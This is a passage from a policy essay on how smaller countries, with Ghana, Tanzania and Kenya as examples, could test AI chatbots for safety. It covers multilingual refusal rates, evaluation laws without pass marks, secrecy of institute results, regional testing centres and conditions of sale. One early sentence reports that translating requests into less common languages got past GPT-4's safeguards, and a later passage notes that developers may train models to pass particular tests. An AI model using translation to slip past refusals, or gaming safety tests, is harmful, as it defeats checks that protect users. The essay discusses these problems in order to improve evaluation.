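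A clinic in Tanzania therefore can't assume that an English safety score applies to patients who write in Swahili. Scores in Swahili and Somali also matter in Britain. Yong and colleagues, whose work *SomaliBench Eval* cites, showed that translating a request into a less common language could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Anyone in London can do this with a translation tool, so testing a language also benefits countries that don't use it.

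### Rules that require a test but not a result

Many governments already ask for evaluations. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six are in binding law. Four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four apply to the company that built the model, and that includes Korea's Article 30, which is weak.

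Ninety of the provisions provide for companies and agencies to assess themselves, and 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Twenty-three provisions build capacity first, setting up things like institutes, toolkits or standards programmes without requiring any evaluations.

The provisions name sixteen kinds of check, from audits to red teaming. Those most relevant to severe risks are rare. Only two provisions mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the main thing to know when judging whether it helps with weapons. Four mention testing whether people can stop or override a system.

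Most of the provisions also set no passing score, which gives regulators little reason to cite a technical standard. If Ghana required developers to test chatbots for dangerous medical advice, one developer could use an international standard with 200 questions, get 40 dangerous answers, file the result and keep selling. Another could ask ten easy questions of its own. Both would have complied, and the second would have spent less. If Ghana instead allowed at most two dangerous answers in every hundred, someone would have to decide which questions count and how to mark the answers. That would give the regulator a reason to name the standard and developers a reason to argue about what it says.

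A passing score is also weak evidence without an agreed testing method. In the network's 2024 pilot, the same model scored 82.7 on a reading test run by the American institute, 77.5 when Singapore's institute ran it and 73.3 when the United Kingdom's did, mainly because the teams wrote their instructions to the model differently. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only when the American institute ran the test.

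Governments have some good reasons to avoid thresholds. No single number suits every use, and developers may train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer in general.

A relative limit would avoid some of these problems. A country could require that a chatbot's refusal rate for harmful requests in each official language be no more than ten percentage points below its rate in English. The model in *LSR* would miss that limit by at least 25 points. A developer could meet the limit by lowering the English rate, so the rule would also need a minimum rate for English. Even so, a small country could write such a rule without first working out the right score for every use.

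### Who sees the results

National institutes often see models and results that outsiders don't. The British institute tests models that companies are not legally required to submit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. These arrangements can give testers early access, but they don't oblige a developer or its government to tell a country such as Ghana what the testers found.

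Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU AI Office could act on its findings. It can demand information from developers, evaluate models itself and seek fines. If the EU restricted a model, other countries would probably hear about the decision, but they might not see the evidence behind it.

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit evaluator METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The month before, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model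 is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related problem of ensuring that such access produces useful results.

What these evaluators publish matters more to a distant government than how much they see. A public report that gives the model's version, the test method and the results by language would be useful in any country. A private briefing for the company might make the model safer for everyone, but a government such as Ghana's could not check whether it had.

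The institutes publish a good deal about their methods but less about particular products. In the second joint exercise, they named the two models but did not disclose which results belonged to which. A Kenyan hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could therefore learn that one was much safer in Swahili, but not which. In the third exercise, they did not name the models. The institutes may have had to promise this confidentiality, or may have wanted to keep attention on methods, but it makes the results much less useful to buyers.

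Some secrecy is reasonable. According to the AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons. Publishing such details could help an attacker, and developers might end up training their models on the questions, which would make the test worthless.

In most countries, risk assessments do not reach the local government. Of the risk-assessment provisions Schwab and colleagues found, fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% do not require sharing at all.

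A government outside the network can still do some testing. The network has published its test sets from the second exercise and the software for running them. Ghana could translate the questions into Twi and run them on an open-weight model it downloads, or on a closed one through ordinary paid access. Running the full set of 699 prompts would be cheap, but marking the answers would take about 58 hours at five minutes each. Ghana would not get access to models before release or to the internals of closed models, and none of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied had either.

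### One core test with local additions

Countries could hold developers to the same requirement everywhere by sharing a core test. A well-equipped institute would test each new model version once, in English, for dangers that come from the model's weights, such as hacking ability. Other countries would accept those results and add their own tests of language, law and common local harms.

Each country would have to enforce the requirement through its own regulator or public purchasing. The network could maintain the core, and ISO and IEC could turn the method into a standard. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists one part of this, testing across languages and cultures, among the points the members already agree on.

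The local part would take more work than it first appears. In the third joint exercise, each language needed translations of 156 tasks and 132 tools. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Most African countries also have several languages, so someone would have to choose which to test.

The design fails if developers can train on the core questions, so the institute would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly, and other countries would have to trust it. The countries that write the core would also decide which harms count. Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant in a joint exercise should lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including how to score it. Kenya, for example, could run the entire fraud test instead of supplying ten tasks for it.

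### The same report for every government

Requiring developers to send every government the same safety report would be cheaper. They already write such reports for the European Commission, and sending them to more governments would cost almost nothing. A jurisdiction with power over developers, such as the EU or a country where they are based, would have to impose the requirement. Ghana could pass a law requiring the report, but it would struggle to punish a developer with no office there.

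The main objection to sending every government the full report is security. If each of 190 governments had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85%. American officials would also be unlikely to let a company send China a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities. A shorter report without the dangerous details could go to everyone, but the European Commission would still know more than Ghana.

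A report is also of little use to a ministry that has nobody to assess it. Even so, a common report with results by language would let hospitals and banks compare products without running tests, and would show when a developer had not tested a language at all.

### Regional testing centres

Countries that can't afford an institute could share one. If it cost $2 million a year and 20 countries split the bill equally, each would pay $100,000. The institute could test models in the region's main languages, keep its own trained markers and repeat the tests when developers changed their models.

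Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than many people expect, at least for modest tests. Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan speech-recognition study that used about 20 hours on advanced chips, and a Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries that ran on a single consumer graphics card. Testing the largest open models would take much more computing power. Permanent staff and funding are harder to get. All twelve projects in the sample depended on temporary resources, and the researchers found no African institution with a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and its own computers.

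A centre that depends on developers for access might also hesitate to criticise them. One African research group tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI. That doesn't mean its results were wrong, but a centre that tests the same company every year should pay for its own access.

Enforcement is the weakest point. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding, and a centre set up under it could not order a developer to fix anything. Its member countries would have to agree in advance what to do about a bad result, such as stopping public hospitals from buying the model until the developer fixed the problem.

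### Evidence as a condition of sale

A country can also bar a company from selling a model until it provides test results. This gives developers the strongest reason to cooperate, because they lose money if they don't. Japan's guideline for government purchases already does something similar. Schwab and colleagues report that it calls for checks before a system's release and after a major model update.

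A small country that requires its own safety test may lose the product, because the developer has to pay for the test. Suppose a Swahili safety test costs $300,000 a year and a developer makes $200,000 a year in Tanzania. If only Tanzania requires the test, the developer will leave. If Kenya and Uganda accept the same results and the developer makes $200,000 a year in each of them too, it makes $600,000 in total and will probably pay. Small countries therefore need to agree on a test before any of them makes it compulsory.

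A ban would be hard to enforce against people who use models online, and trade promises like Indonesia's could limit bans on some physical products. A ban could also harm patients, because a clinic that loses a fairly good chatbot may switch to a worse one that nobody has tested.

Public purchasing would be an easier place to start. A group of health ministries could buy only chatbots whose developers publish evaluation results for the exact version on sale, in the languages patients use, with people checking a sample of the scores. The ministries could enforce the rule by refusing contracts for chatbots that don't meet it, and companies could still sell other products to other buyers.
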